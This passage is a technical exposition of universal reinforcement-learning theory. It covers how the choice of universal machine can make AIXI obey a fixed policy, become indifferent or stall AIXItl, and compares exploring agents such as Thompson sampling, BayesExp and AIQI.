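By lowering the threshold, Leike and Hutter derive a corollary that does not involve the mixture's estimate. For any computable policy π and any ε greater than 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that, in every environment, computable or not, the value of AIXI with ξ′ differs from the value of π by less than ε.

The proof uses discounting. For example, under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, less than 1 per cent of the total weight lies beyond the first 44 steps, so two policies that act alike for those steps differ in value by less than ε = 0.01. The proof therefore only has to make AIXI follow the target policy for 44 steps, whatever percepts it receives.

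There are only finitely many histories of that length or shorter, because the sets of actions and percepts are finite. After each of them, the original mixture gives a positive expected reward for continuing to follow π. This is because the class contains an environment that reproduces exactly those percepts and then gives a reward of 1 forever, and the history cannot have lowered that environment's weight. The smallest of these expected rewards is therefore greater than 0. If the dogmatic prior is built for a positive threshold below that minimum, the condition of the theorem holds after every obedient history of up to 44 steps, and AIXI follows π throughout them.

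The whole construction needs a machine with an opening of only moderate length. If only two percepts are possible, a list of 44 of them takes 44 bits, and the program for an environment that prints the list and then gives reward 1 forever is only somewhat longer. That environment's weight sets a lower limit on the estimates, so an opening of about 44 bits, plus the overhead of such a program, is enough.

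With a finite lifetime, the designer can make AIXI imitate the policy exactly. If AIXI cares only about the first m steps, the designer can choose a threshold that covers all of them, which makes π(h) the only optimal action at every step. The policy need not be computable, since a program can store any deterministic policy for m steps as a finite table. Leike and Hutter title this result "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI".

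*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* restates their work as showing that any policy in any environment can be optimal on some universal machine. This is accurate for finite lifetimes and deterministic policies. It slightly overstates the result for unlimited lifetimes, where the corollary covers only computable policies and AIXI's value comes arbitrarily close to theirs but may not equal it.

### Failures at simple tasks

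An agent can't be expected to do well in every computable environment, since some contain traps that it can't foresee. Leike and Hutter therefore asked whether AIXI at least succeeds in every environment of certain simpler kinds. Without further assumptions about the machine, AIXI isn't guaranteed to do so for any of the kinds they considered.

The first example is sequence prediction, the task at which Solomonoff's theory excels. The agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy that is right only on every third bit earns an average reward of 1/3. This is well above a threshold of 1/8, so a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow the policy. AIXI then gets only a third of the bits right, while an agent that guessed by tossing a coin would get half of them right.

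For example, suppose the sequence consists entirely of 1s and π prescribes the guesses 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. After a while AIXI can predict that its next guess of 0 will get no reward, but it still guesses 0 because guessing 1 would depart from π. With γ = 0.9, continuing to follow π is worth about 0.30 just after a correct guess, when two wrong guesses come next, and about 0.37 just before the next correct guess. Both values are far above 0.125, the most that departing could be worth on the three-bit machine.

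The bounds on wrong predictions do not rule out this failure, because they apply to a predictor that names the bit it considers more probable. AIXI instead names the bit that it expects to bring the most reward over its whole future. In the true environment these are the same bit, since guesses have no effect on later bits. But AIXI has to learn that it is in such an environment, and its prior gives most of its weight to environments where a guess that departs from the policy forfeits all later reward.

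Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In such an environment, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI going around any loop of states that provides some expected reward, even if a neighboring state gives far more. The same holds if AIXI sees only part of the current state. It also holds if the process is "ergodic", meaning that the agent can always get back to where it was, so exploring would do no permanent harm. The prior can still deter AIXI from exploring because it also covers many environments that are not ergodic.

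In general, AIXI can get stuck on any bandit arm with an expected reward above zero. The arm that pays 0.3 was an easy case, but AIXI could also get stuck on an arm that pays 0.001 if the machine has ten opening bits. The threshold on that machine is 1/1024, or about 0.00098, so the arm's reward is high enough once the estimate has settled close enough to its true value.

### When the agent breaks free

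If AIXI expects almost no reward from obeying, it has little to lose by departing. Suppose the left arm turns out to give a reward of only 0.05, which is below the threshold of the three-bit machine. AIXI's decision then depends on the right arm's expected reward under ξ. If that is 0.6, the right arm is worth 0.6/8 = 0.075 to AIXI, which is more than 0.05, so AIXI tries it. If it is 0.3, the right arm is worth only 0.0375, and AIXI stays with the left arm. AIXI may therefore depart when its estimate of the value of obeying is below ε, but it doesn't always do so.

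If the left arm gives no reward, AIXI will eventually try the right one. Suppose that the true bandit has a weight of 2^(−10) in ξ. Its predictions are always correct, so this weight can't fall, and pulling the right arm always has an expected reward of at least 1/8 × 2^(−10) × 0.9, or about 0.0001. The expected reward from obedience sinks towards zero. Once it falls below 0.0001, AIXI pulls the right arm and receives 0.9, which refutes the dogma. A supervisor who controlled the rewards could therefore free the agent by withholding all reward for obedience. On a machine with 40 opening bits, the supervisor would have to be extremely consistent, since an expected reward of a trillionth per step is enough to keep the agent obedient.

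Leike and Hutter mention another exception. An agent that always looks only one step ahead succeeds at sequence prediction, as Hutter had shown in his 2005 book. They describe such an agent as so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it.

The example with the 1s shows how this fits with the theorem. An agent with a horizon of one step ignores the reward for the correct guess due three steps from now. When π prescribes a 0, the value of obeying is therefore only the probability that 0 is the right guess, which falls towards zero as the agent learns the pattern. The value eventually drops below any positive threshold, so, as with the arm that gives no reward, the agent eventually guesses 1, and the reward for being right disproves the predicted punishment. With longer horizons, the later reward keeps the value of obeying from falling so far. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.4, its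 lowest point is about 0.10, which is too low for the three-bit machine's guarantee, but a fourth opening bit lowers the threshold to 0.0625 and restores the guarantee.

However, a short horizon doesn't free the agent in every task. In the bandit whose left arm gives a reward of 0.3, an agent that cares only about the next reward keeps pulling that arm. It expects at most 0.125 from switching, because the punishing environment gives zero reward forever, starting with the first reward after the switch.

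## In what other ways can the machine disable the agent?

The dogmatic prior leaves AIXI with one acceptable action at each step. Leike and Hutter also built a machine that makes AIXI value all actions equally. In his thesis, Leike added a machine that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from acting at all.

### A machine that scrambles the actions

Suppose that AIXI has a finite lifetime of m steps and only two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine U′ reads m bits from its random tape and then runs U on the rest of the tape. At step t, it combines the agent's action with the t-th of those bits by "exclusive or" before passing it to U, so the action is flipped if the bit is 1 and unchanged if it is 0. After step m, U′ passes all actions on unchanged. U′ is universal because any program for U runs the same way on U′ when m zeros are put in front of it.

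Every setting s of the scrambling bits has the same probability, so

ξ′(percepts | actions) = the average of ξ(percepts | actions xor s) over all 2^m settings s

In this example, m = 2 and the percepts are a reward of 1 at both steps. The mixture ξ gives these percepts probability 0.40 after the actions 00, 0.20 after 01, 0.15 after 10 and 0.05 after 11. Each cell of the table shows which actions reach U, followed by the probability of the two rewards.

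| Agent's actions | Bits 00 | Bits 01 | Bits 10 | Bits 11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00: 0.40 | 01: 0.20 | 10: 0.15 | 11: 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 01 | 01: 0.20 | 00: 0.40 | 11: 0.05 | 10: 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10: 0.15 | 11: 0.05 | 00: 0.40 | 01: 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 11: 0.05 | 10: 0.15 | 01: 0.20 | 00: 0.40 | 0.20 |

Every row contains the same four numbers in a different order because, whatever the agent does, each pair of actions reaches U under exactly one setting of the bits. The same is true for any other percepts and any m, so according to ξ′ the agent's actions don't affect what it receives during its lifetime. Every policy therefore has the same value, which is the value in ξ of choosing each action by tossing a coin.

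Leike and Hutter call this universal prior the indifference prior. Since every policy is optimal, AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. If there are more than two actions, the designer can number them from 0 and have the machine add a random number to each action, wrapping around after the last one.

Experience during the m steps doesn't restore a preference. Suppose that in the true environment action 0 always gives a reward of 1 and action 1 never does, and that the agent has taken action 0 ten times and been rewarded each time. The eleventh action passes through a new scrambling bit, and the first ten percepts contain no information about it, so AIXI still expects the same from both actions. AIXI also becomes more and more confident in the false belief that its actions make no difference. The ten rewards are certain in an environment that gives a reward of 1 whatever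 the agent does. On this machine, they have probability 1/1024 in the true environment, because all ten scrambling bits would have to be 0.

### What happens if the agent lives longer?

Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because every program on it is longer than m bits. The first m bits only scramble actions. For a lifetime of a million steps, even a program that only ever returns zero reward would be more than a million bits long.

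They also point out that the machine has to be built for the agent's lifetime. If the designer builds it for two steps and the agent lives for three, the third action reaches U unchanged. Policies that choose different third actions can then have different values, so not every policy is optimal.

A longer lifetime doesn't restore AIXI's preferences among the first m actions, however, because averaging over the scrambling bits removes the influence of those actions on all percepts, including later ones. In the example of the two doors, the agent makes its only choice at the first step, so a single scrambling bit makes it indifferent between the doors however long it lives. An exact tie between all policies requires a finite lifetime, but if the agent discounts the future, enough scrambling bits produce a near-tie even without one. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, for example, 44 scrambling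 bits keep the values of any two policies in ξ′ within 0.01 of each other.

### One machine for all policies, or one for each

The indifference prior uses one machine to make every policy optimal. The finite-lifetime corollary from the dogmatic prior instead shows that each deterministic policy is the only optimal one under some machine.

With two actions, two possible percepts and a lifetime of two steps, a policy specifies the first action and a second action for each possible first percept, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. On the machine with two scrambling bits, all eight are optimal. By the corollary, each of the eight policies also has its own machine on which AIXI has to follow that policy, however it breaks ties.

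The two kinds of prior also react differently to small changes. By the mixing lemma, a designer can add a thousandth of the old mixture to the indifference prior:

ξ″ = 0.999 · ξ′ + 0.001 · ξ

All policies have the same value in ξ′, so only the second term can distinguish between them. ξ″ and ξ therefore have the same best policies, and AIXI behaves as it did on the old machine for its whole lifetime. The same change to a dogmatic prior with ε = 1/8 only raises the threshold for obedience from 0.125 to about 0.126. The indifference prior shows that a universal prior can leave AIXI without any guidance, but the effect depends on an exact balance that a designer would have to arrange deliberately, whereas the dogmatic prior doesn't need such precision.

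### AIXItl, which acts only on proofs

No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, constructed AIXItl, a version that limits each candidate program to length l and computing time t per step.

Hutter first considered a more direct method, which restricts AIXI to environments that short, fast programs can compute and then searches through all sequences of actions. He rejected it because he could guarantee only that it would do as well as other brute-force planners, which play chess badly. AIXItl instead chooses among complete agent programs. At every step, each program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected future reward under ξ if that program stays in control. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

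A program that always claimed the maximum would win every time, however bad its actions were. AIXItl therefore admits only programs with a proof that they never overrate themselves. Hutter calls such a program a valid approximation: after every possible history, its claim is at most its true value in ξ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Write down every string up to some fixed length and check whether it is a proof, in a chosen formal system, that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs for which it finds a proof.
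2. Discard those that are longer than l bits.
3. At each step, run the remaining programs for at most t units of time each. If a program doesn't answer in time, count its claim as 0.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest claim, observe the percept, and return to item 3.

If one verified program outputs a self-rating of 0.3, another outputs 0.55 and an unverified program outputs 0.9, AIXItl follows the second. A different program may win at the next step, so each program must be able to continue from a position that other programs produced. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game, which is usually hard.

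On an ordinary machine, suitable proofs exist. A program can approximate ξ from below for a limited time and report the expected reward it has found, which can't be an overestimate. (For this purpose Hutter leaves out the division by the probability of the history. The omission doesn't affect the ranking of the programs.) With more time, such reports come as close as desired to the best possible value.

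Each step of AIXItl takes time of the order of t · 2^l, and a maximum length l of only 100 bits allows about 10^30 programs. Checking the proofs beforehand usually takes far longer still. Hutter proved that AIXItl always claims at least as much reward as any program within the limits that has a sufficiently short proof of validity. He acknowledged that some good programs might be valid but have no proof, or only a very long one.

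### The Gödel prior

Leike constructed a machine on which no program has such a proof. He named the resulting prior after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any sufficiently rich and consistent formal system can neither prove nor disprove some statements. One is that the system is consistent, meaning that its axioms lead to no contradiction. Leike uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, as his formal system.

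Let q be a program that lists all the consequences of the axioms of Peano arithmetic and stops if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q runs forever, but nobody can prove within Peano arithmetic that it does, because that would prove the system's consistency from its own axioms.

At step k of the interaction, the new machine U′ first runs q for k steps. If q stops within those k steps, U′ outputs a claimed value of 2, whatever program it is running. Otherwise it does what U would do.

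Since q never stops, U′ always does what U does. But suppose someone could prove in Peano arithmetic that a program p, running on U′, is a valid approximation.

1. If q ever stopped, U′ would output a claim of 2 for every program. No true value exceeds 1, so every program would overrate itself. This is provable in Peano arithmetic.
2. It follows, also provably, that if any program is valid, q never stops.
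3. Together with the supposed proof that p is valid, this would give a proof that q never stops, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem no such proof exists if Peano arithmetic is consistent. So there is no proof that p is valid.

The argument applies to every p, even a program that always claims 0, which would normally be the easiest to verify. Raising t, l or the permitted length of proofs makes no difference, so AIXItl never has a program whose action it could take. Hutter's theorem about AIXItl remains true on this machine, but it compares AIXItl only with verified programs, which don't exist here.

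For any particular number of steps, one can prove in Peano arithmetic that U and U′ agree, by running q that far and noting that it hasn't stopped. But a valid approximation has to be valid at every step, and Peano arithmetic has no proof that covers all steps at once.

The Gödel prior assigns the same probabilities as the old prior. AIXI would behave identically on the two machines, since its definition refers only to what a machine computes. AIXItl also depends on how the machine is described, because its proofs are about that description. If the designer replaces the description of U′ with that of U, AIXItl works again. The designer could also add the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom, which would make it provable that q never stops. But the stronger system cannot prove its own consistency either, so the same construction yields another machine that disables AIXItl. Leike notes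 that the result holds for every formal system with this limitation.

### Approximating AIXI without proofs

This failure comes from requiring a proof, and Leike argues that a computable version of AIXI doesn't need one. He calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and its formal system "another point of failure".

His alternative uses limit-computable policies whose value is within any chosen margin of AIXI's. An anytime algorithm, which gives its current answer whenever it is stopped, can find their actions. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, adds up the weights of those that reproduce the percepts, and uses the totals to estimate the value of each action. Limiting the computation gives a computable agent.

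On the Gödel machine, this method works as it does on U. Each calculation runs q for a finite number of steps, then continues even though q hasn't stopped. In 2003 Hutter expected AIXItl's behavior to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as its limits grew. The Gödel prior rules this out for at least one machine, because no program is verified at any limit. Given enough time, Leike's approximation comes as close to AIXI's value as desired on any machine.

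That makes it a remedy only for the Gödel prior. On a machine with a dogmatic prior, the agent's value approaches that of following the prescribed policy, so more computing time makes it follow that policy more closely. On the machine that scrambles actions, every policy has the highest possible value, so more computing time gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another.

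## Does experience, or added exploration, remove the machine's influence?

More computing time doesn't correct a bad prior, and more experience may not either, even though AIXI adjusts its weights after every percept. Whatever the machine, AIXI learns how much reward its own policy will bring, but it may never learn what other policies would bring. No choice of machine makes it explore enough to find out in every environment. Some other agents do explore enough, so a bad machine only delays their learning, but the delay can be of any length and the exploration that ends it is dangerous.

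### What AIXI learns about its own policy

Suppose an agent follows a policy π in an environment μ from AIXI's class. Leike proves that, with probability 1,

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0 as the history h grows

He calls this on-policy value convergence. Hutter's 2005 book has a weaker version, in which the expected error tends to zero.

The proof starts from dominance, which means that the mixture ξ gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that predictions with this property eventually merge with the truth. After a long enough history, ξ and μ give almost the same probability to every event in the agent's future, however distant, as long as the agent keeps following π. A value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so the two values can't differ by more than the largest difference between these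 probabilities.

The theorem compares two values of the same policy, and that policy also chose the actions in h. It does not bound the error in the estimated value of any other policy. On a dogmatic machine, AIXI can therefore underrate a bandit's better arm forever without violating the theorem.

### Exploration ends on every machine

A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the difference between its value and the best value attainable from the agent's current position tends to zero over time. Rewards the agent has already missed don't count against it.

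Laurent Orseau proved in work published in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI doesn't meet this standard. His theorem covers every policy that is Bayes-optimal, meaning it has the highest expected value, under a prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments. Leike gives the following proof.

1. Consider an environment with a safe action, which always pays 0.5, and a detour, which pays nothing for a long time and then leads back to the start. A detour that begins at step t lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight is left. Let w be the prior weight of this environment.
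2. Suppose the agent takes infinitely many detours. At the start of each one, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t. By on-policy convergence, the agent's own estimate at these moments must also tend to zero.
3. Always taking the safe action is worth 0.5 in this environment. The environment is deterministic and its predictions are always right, so its weight never falls below w, and the safe plan is always worth at least w/2 in the mixture. A Bayes-optimal agent never prefers a plan with a lower estimate than that. The agent therefore takes no more detours after some step t₀.
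4. Now change the environment so that, after t₀, the action that used to start a detour pays 1 forever. The agent sees the same percepts as before and acts in the same way. It receives 0.5 at every step when it could have 1.

This proof depends on the machine only through w, which is positive on every universal machine. Orseau's result therefore applies to AIXI on any universal machine, however reasonable, whereas the dogmatic prior requires a contrived one. He calls the phenomenon the "good enough effect" because the agent eventually settles for what it has. The time t₀ at which this happens can still differ between machines, so an environment that defeats AIXI on one machine might not defeat it on another.

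AIXI's class of environments is too large for a worked example, so *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses a Bayesian agent with a much smaller class. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either always gives 0, or gives 0 before some step i and 1 from step i onward. The agent assigns a weight of 1/2 to action 1 always giving 0, and each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, ... gets a weight of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)). The agent discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9.

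At step 0 there is a chance of 1/4 that action 1 already pays. Trying it once, and returning to action 0 if it fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent has to explore early on. But suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. All starting steps up to 100 drop out, and the later ones together have a probability of only 1/103. Any plan that begins with another test is now worth at most

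1/103 × 1 + 102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.455

That is less than 0.5, so the agent takes action 0. This action gives the same reward under every hypothesis, so the agent learns nothing from it, and the limit of 0.455 applies at every later step. Even if action 1 starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent will not discover this.

The same calculation shows how a different machine would affect testing. A test can be worthwhile only if the agent gives "never" a probability below 10/11. With the original weights, the agent stops testing for good once a test fails at step 8 or later. If another machine gives "never" a weight of only 0.05 and divides the remaining 0.95 among the starting steps in the same proportions, the agent may keep testing much longer, but it still stops for good once a test fails at step 188 or later.

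### An exception for forgiving environments

Hutter's 2005 book contains a positive result for a smaller class, Markov decision processes that have finitely many states and are ergodic, so the agent can always get back to where it was. If the agent's mixture contains only such processes and its horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal.

The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy with another policy. A policy's loss is the difference between the best attainable value and the policy's own value. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest possible average loss over the candidate environments, weighted by their current weights. Its loss in the true environment, multiplied by that environment's weight, is one term of this average, so it is at most the average. With probability 1, the true environment's weight does not tend to zero. So if another policy's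 loss tends to zero in every candidate environment, the Bayes-optimal policy's loss in the true environment must also tend to zero.

In an ergodic process, an agent can forget everything, explore the whole process from scratch, and then do what is best. For a given level of confidence, this exploration takes a fixed number of steps. If it takes a thousand steps and the agent plans a million steps ahead, the agent loses very little reward by exploring.

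The argument requires both conditions. Under geometric discounting the horizon stays the same length, and Leike notes that a prior similar to the dogmatic one can then trap the agent even within the class of ergodic processes. The agent must also rule out all environments outside that class from the start, which AIXI doesn't do.

### Three kinds of eventual success

For the full class of computable environments, an agent needs more exploration than AIXI's own calculation recommends. How much more depends on what "tends to zero" means when chance is involved:

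- Strong asymptotic optimality means that the loss tends to zero with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean means that the expected loss tends to zero. The agent may go on making costly mistakes forever, as long as the probability of one at step t shrinks towards zero.
- Weak asymptotic optimality means that the average loss over all steps so far tends to zero with probability 1. The agent may make costly mistakes forever if they take up a vanishing share of its time.

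Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It can be weakly optimal because these steps become ever rarer, but it isn't optimal in mean because the expected loss at each of them remains large. If the agent instead makes a mistake at each step t with probability 1/t, independently of the other steps, it can be optimal in mean. But with probability 1 the mistakes never stop, so it isn't strongly optimal.

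An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, because the environment could change after it stops exploring. Each period of exploration also has to last for the effective horizon, because a reward may lie at the end of a path of that length, and an agent that always turns back earlier would never discover it. The effective horizon at step t is the number of steps it takes for the remaining discount weight to fall to a small share ε of its value at t, for example 44 steps if γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

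Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. If the effective horizon grows in proportion to the elapsed time t, no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because each attempt at exploration takes up a fixed share of that time.

### Agents that keep exploring

Lattimore's agent BayesExp, from 2013, adds exploration to AIXI whenever there is enough left to learn. It measures this by expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects its uncertainty about the environment to fall. It also uses a threshold that shrinks towards zero over time, and at each decision it works as follows:

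1. Calculate the largest information gain that any policy could be expected to bring within the effective horizon.
2. If this is above the threshold, follow the policy that maximizes information gain for the whole effective horizon, ignoring rewards.
3. Otherwise, do what AIXI would do for one step.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon never shrinks but grows more slowly than t, and the threshold falls slowly enough. The proof, as Cohen and colleagues explain it, relies on the prior having finite entropy. The agent then has only a finite amount of information to gain, so its exploration phases become rarer, and between them it has nearly correct beliefs about all its actions, including those it isn't taking.

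On a dogmatic machine, AIXI expects departing from the prescribed policy to reduce its reward, but departing is also informative. With weights of 1/8 on the old mixture and 7/8 on the punishing environment, the agent's uncertainty about which is right is 0.54 bits, and a single departure may resolve it. BayesExp will therefore depart once the threshold is low enough. With ten opening bits instead of three, the uncertainty is only about 0.011 bits, so BayesExp may take longer to depart.

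Thompson sampling achieves something similar by drawing lots. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems, and Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested it for general environments in 2010. Leike uses this version:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
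3. Update the weights and draw again.

He proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment of any countable class, with no extra condition on the discount function. The earlier *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) describes its results as the first of this kind under such general conditions.

Leike informally divides the possible draws into three groups. Some environments have a best policy that also does well in the true one, so the agent loses little reward by drawing them. Others predict more reward than the true environment can give, and the agent discovers this when it follows their best policy and the rewards fall short. The rest predict too little reward. Following their best policy may not refute them, since the true environment may behave exactly as they predict along that path. A punishing environment that keeps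 AIXI at the worse arm of a bandit belongs to this group. But the true environment is among the candidates and keeps its weight, so the agent also repeatedly draws environments from the first group, and the better rewards then refute the pessimistic ones.

On a dogmatic machine with ten opening bits, an agent that has always obeyed has about one chance in a thousand, at each draw, of picking a world without the punishment. Such a draw may lead it to the better arm, where one reward refutes the dogma. On average this takes at least a thousand draws, or about 45,000 steps if the agent acts on each draw for 44 steps. With 40 opening bits it takes at least a trillion draws. The machine's designer can make the wait arbitrarily long, but it will always be finite.

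Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In Leike's counterexample, the agent keeps sampling environments in which a path to a high reward has recently opened. Each time, it sets off along the path and follows its plan for one step too many. With γ = 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value at that moment, and with probability 1 this happens infinitely often. Leike left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly optimal, but Leike's theorem doesn't establish that.

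Another agent, Inq, is strongly optimal under geometric or similar discounting. Like BayesExp, it seeks information, but it decides at random whether to explore, with a probability that depends on the expected information gain from exploratory bursts of various lengths.

Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied optimistic agents, which act on the most favorable candidate environment that the evidence hasn't yet excluded. If one candidate punishes a departure and another rewards it, the agent departs, however small the second one's weight. According to Cohen and colleagues, optimism gives weak optimality only in a restricted set of environments. One difficulty with the full class is that, after any number of failures, there is still a computable environment, consistent with the evidence, in which one more attempt earns a reward of 1 forever.

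### An agent without a model of the world

All these agents maintain beliefs about environments. AIQI, presented in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), instead learns only how much reward tends to follow each of its actions. For every available action, it uses a weighted mixture of prediction rules to predict the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability τ it picks an action at random. AIQI can calculate the reward over H steps only after those steps are over, so it adds these totals to its record at intervals of at least H steps.

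Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can be made strongly asymptotically optimal up to any margin ε greater than 0. With suitable parameters, its loss eventually stays below any fixed level above ε, with probability 1. The margin doesn't vanish, because AIQI never stops taking random actions. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires τ of at most 0.001, at least 1,000 levels and predictions over 66 steps. The main proof assumes geometric discounting, but Kim and Lee extend it to discount functions that fall faster.

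The theorem also requires a "grain of truth". AIQI's mixture must include the correct probabilities of its own future rewards in each environment that the theorem covers. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the mixture. Kim and Lee show that one can meet this condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

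As long as this condition holds, any positive weights on the prediction rules will work, so here too the choice of weights affects only how long the agent takes. Kim and Lee also show that an agent that is strongly optimal up to a margin eventually comes within that margin of the best value under any mixture over the same environments, including one that began as dogmatic. If one of AIQI's random actions departs from the prescribed policy and brings a reward, that reward refutes the punishing environment, and the dogmatic mixture no longer favors obedience.

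Self-AIXI, a close relative of AIXI, learns to predict its own future actions as well as the environment, and chooses the action with the highest predicted value. Kim and Lee prove that it also becomes optimal up to a margin if it occasionally takes a random action.

### The price of patience

An asymptotically optimal agent remains so after any change to its first million steps, provided that it can still return to the same way of acting. Leike observes that such an agent can be "arbitrarily lazy" for any finite time. This fits badly with discounting, which gives the early steps the most weight.

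The waiting times can be enormous even without a hostile prior. With two actions and τ = 0.001, AIQI takes its less favored action about once in 2,000 steps. If discovering something requires ten such actions in a row, each attempt succeeds with probability about 10^(−33).

Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains, by the agent's own estimate. Leike gives the example of a bandit with n + 1 arms. One known arm pays 1 − ε, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent takes the known arm if ε is small. Thompson sampling always draws a world in which some untried arm is the best, so it tries about half of them before it finds the one that pays 1. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the Bayes-optimal agent misses out on a total reward of 1 over a hundred steps, and Thompson sampling misses out on about 50.

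Over a long enough time such losses become negligible, if the environment allows the agent to recover. Regret is how much less total reward an agent is expected to collect than the policy that is best from the start. Leike proves that Thompson sampling's average regret per step tends to zero in every "recoverable" environment, meaning one where the loss from behaving badly up to step t, and optimally afterwards, tends to zero as t grows. The discount weights must also be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than t. Two Thompson samplers on different machines therefore end up with the same average reward in such an environment, which is a weak invariance theorem of the kind that AIXI lacks.

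But computable environments need not be recoverable. Suppose that in one world the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to nothing, and in another world the doors are swapped. Whichever door an agent chooses first, it gets no reward in one of these worlds. An asymptotically optimal agent behind the wrong door still meets the standard without receiving any reward, since all its remaining actions are equally bad.

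### Why such agents test every trap

Cohen and colleagues prove that these agents face more than a risk of falling into a trap. They assume that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, so it can't reach a state where its reward stays nearly perfect forever. Under this assumption, if a kind of situation occurs infinitely often and a program can recognize it, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent will follow every computable course of action from it infinitely often, for any given number of steps.

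To see why, suppose the agent stops after the n-th attempt. There is a computable environment that matches the true one up to that point but gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent makes attempt n + 1. The agent can't tell the two apart without making that attempt, so it stops in the second environment too. Its loss there does not tend to zero, which contradicts strong optimality.

Some of the things the agent tries may destroy it. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 per cent, and the chance of surviving endless attempts is zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that any event will either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that after some time there is no recognizable opportunity to bring it about. The agent will therefore be either destroyed or "incapacitated", their word for an agent so restricted that it couldn't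 destroy itself if it tried. Their result for weakly optimal agents is slightly narrower and covers only opportunities that recur with some minimum frequency. They add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time behave this way even without the assumption about perfect reward. AIQI came later, but it takes random actions at a fixed rate, so it too will eventually try any short series of actions that remains available.

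The environment in this proof is like the dogmatic one, but with a promise in place of the threat. An agent that weighs such possibilities by their probability depends on the machine that determines those probabilities. An asymptotically optimal agent escapes this dependence because it eventually tests every promise, however improbable. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but realised that he might be missing something wonderful for the rest of his life. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test such a possibility.

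Cohen and colleagues therefore think AIXI can reasonably decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk. That defense is convincing if AIXI's weights measure risk sensibly, but with a dogmatic machine the same caution keeps AIXI from pulling a harmless lever.

### Letting someone else choose the actions

A teacher who knows which actions are safe could supply the missing experience. Since information alone can't undo a dogmatic prior, the teacher has to take control of AIXI's actions.

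In the earlier bandit, whose left arm pays 0.3 and whose right arm pays 0.9, AIXI on the three-bit machine needs to pull the right arm only once to return to the old mixture. It then acts on that mixture from then on, including any biases the mixture has.

A longer learning phase can remove those biases too. Leike points out that Hutter's theorem about loss, which gave the exception for ergodic processes, also applies to histories produced by another policy. Hutter's book isn't explicit about where the histories come from, which Leike says has caused great confusion. If the other policy explores enough, the Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal along the resulting history. But it is hard to know when to end the learning phase, because AIXI's policy must first be close to the best one for the true environment, and nobody can check this without knowing that environment. Even then, by Orseau's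 theorem, AIXI may miss a later change in the environment once it acts on its own.

A designer who knows how long the learning phase will last can make it useless against the dogma. If it lasts 1,000 steps, the punishing environment can copy the old mixture for those steps, whatever the actions are, and punish departures from the dogma only from step 1,001 onward. By the mixing lemma, the result is still a universal prior, with the same three-bit penalty. Even if the teacher pulls the right arm 500 times and gets a reward of 0.9 every time, both hypotheses predict this equally well, so the old mixture keeps weight 1/8 and the punishing environment 7/8. When the teacher leaves, AIXI values another pull of the right arm at no more than 0.125, so it pulls the left arm for a reward of 0.3 from then on.

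If the designer doesn't know the length of the phase, he can spread the 7/8 over all possible starting times, for example by giving punishments that begin after step k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)). Each rewarded departure then rules out the punishments that should already have begun. If the teacher last rewards a departure at step K, the remaining punishments have a total probability of 7/(K + 7), which is 41 per cent for K = 10 and 0.7 per cent for K = 1,000. A patient teacher can therefore overcome any such prior that is fixed in advance, as long as departures bring rewards.

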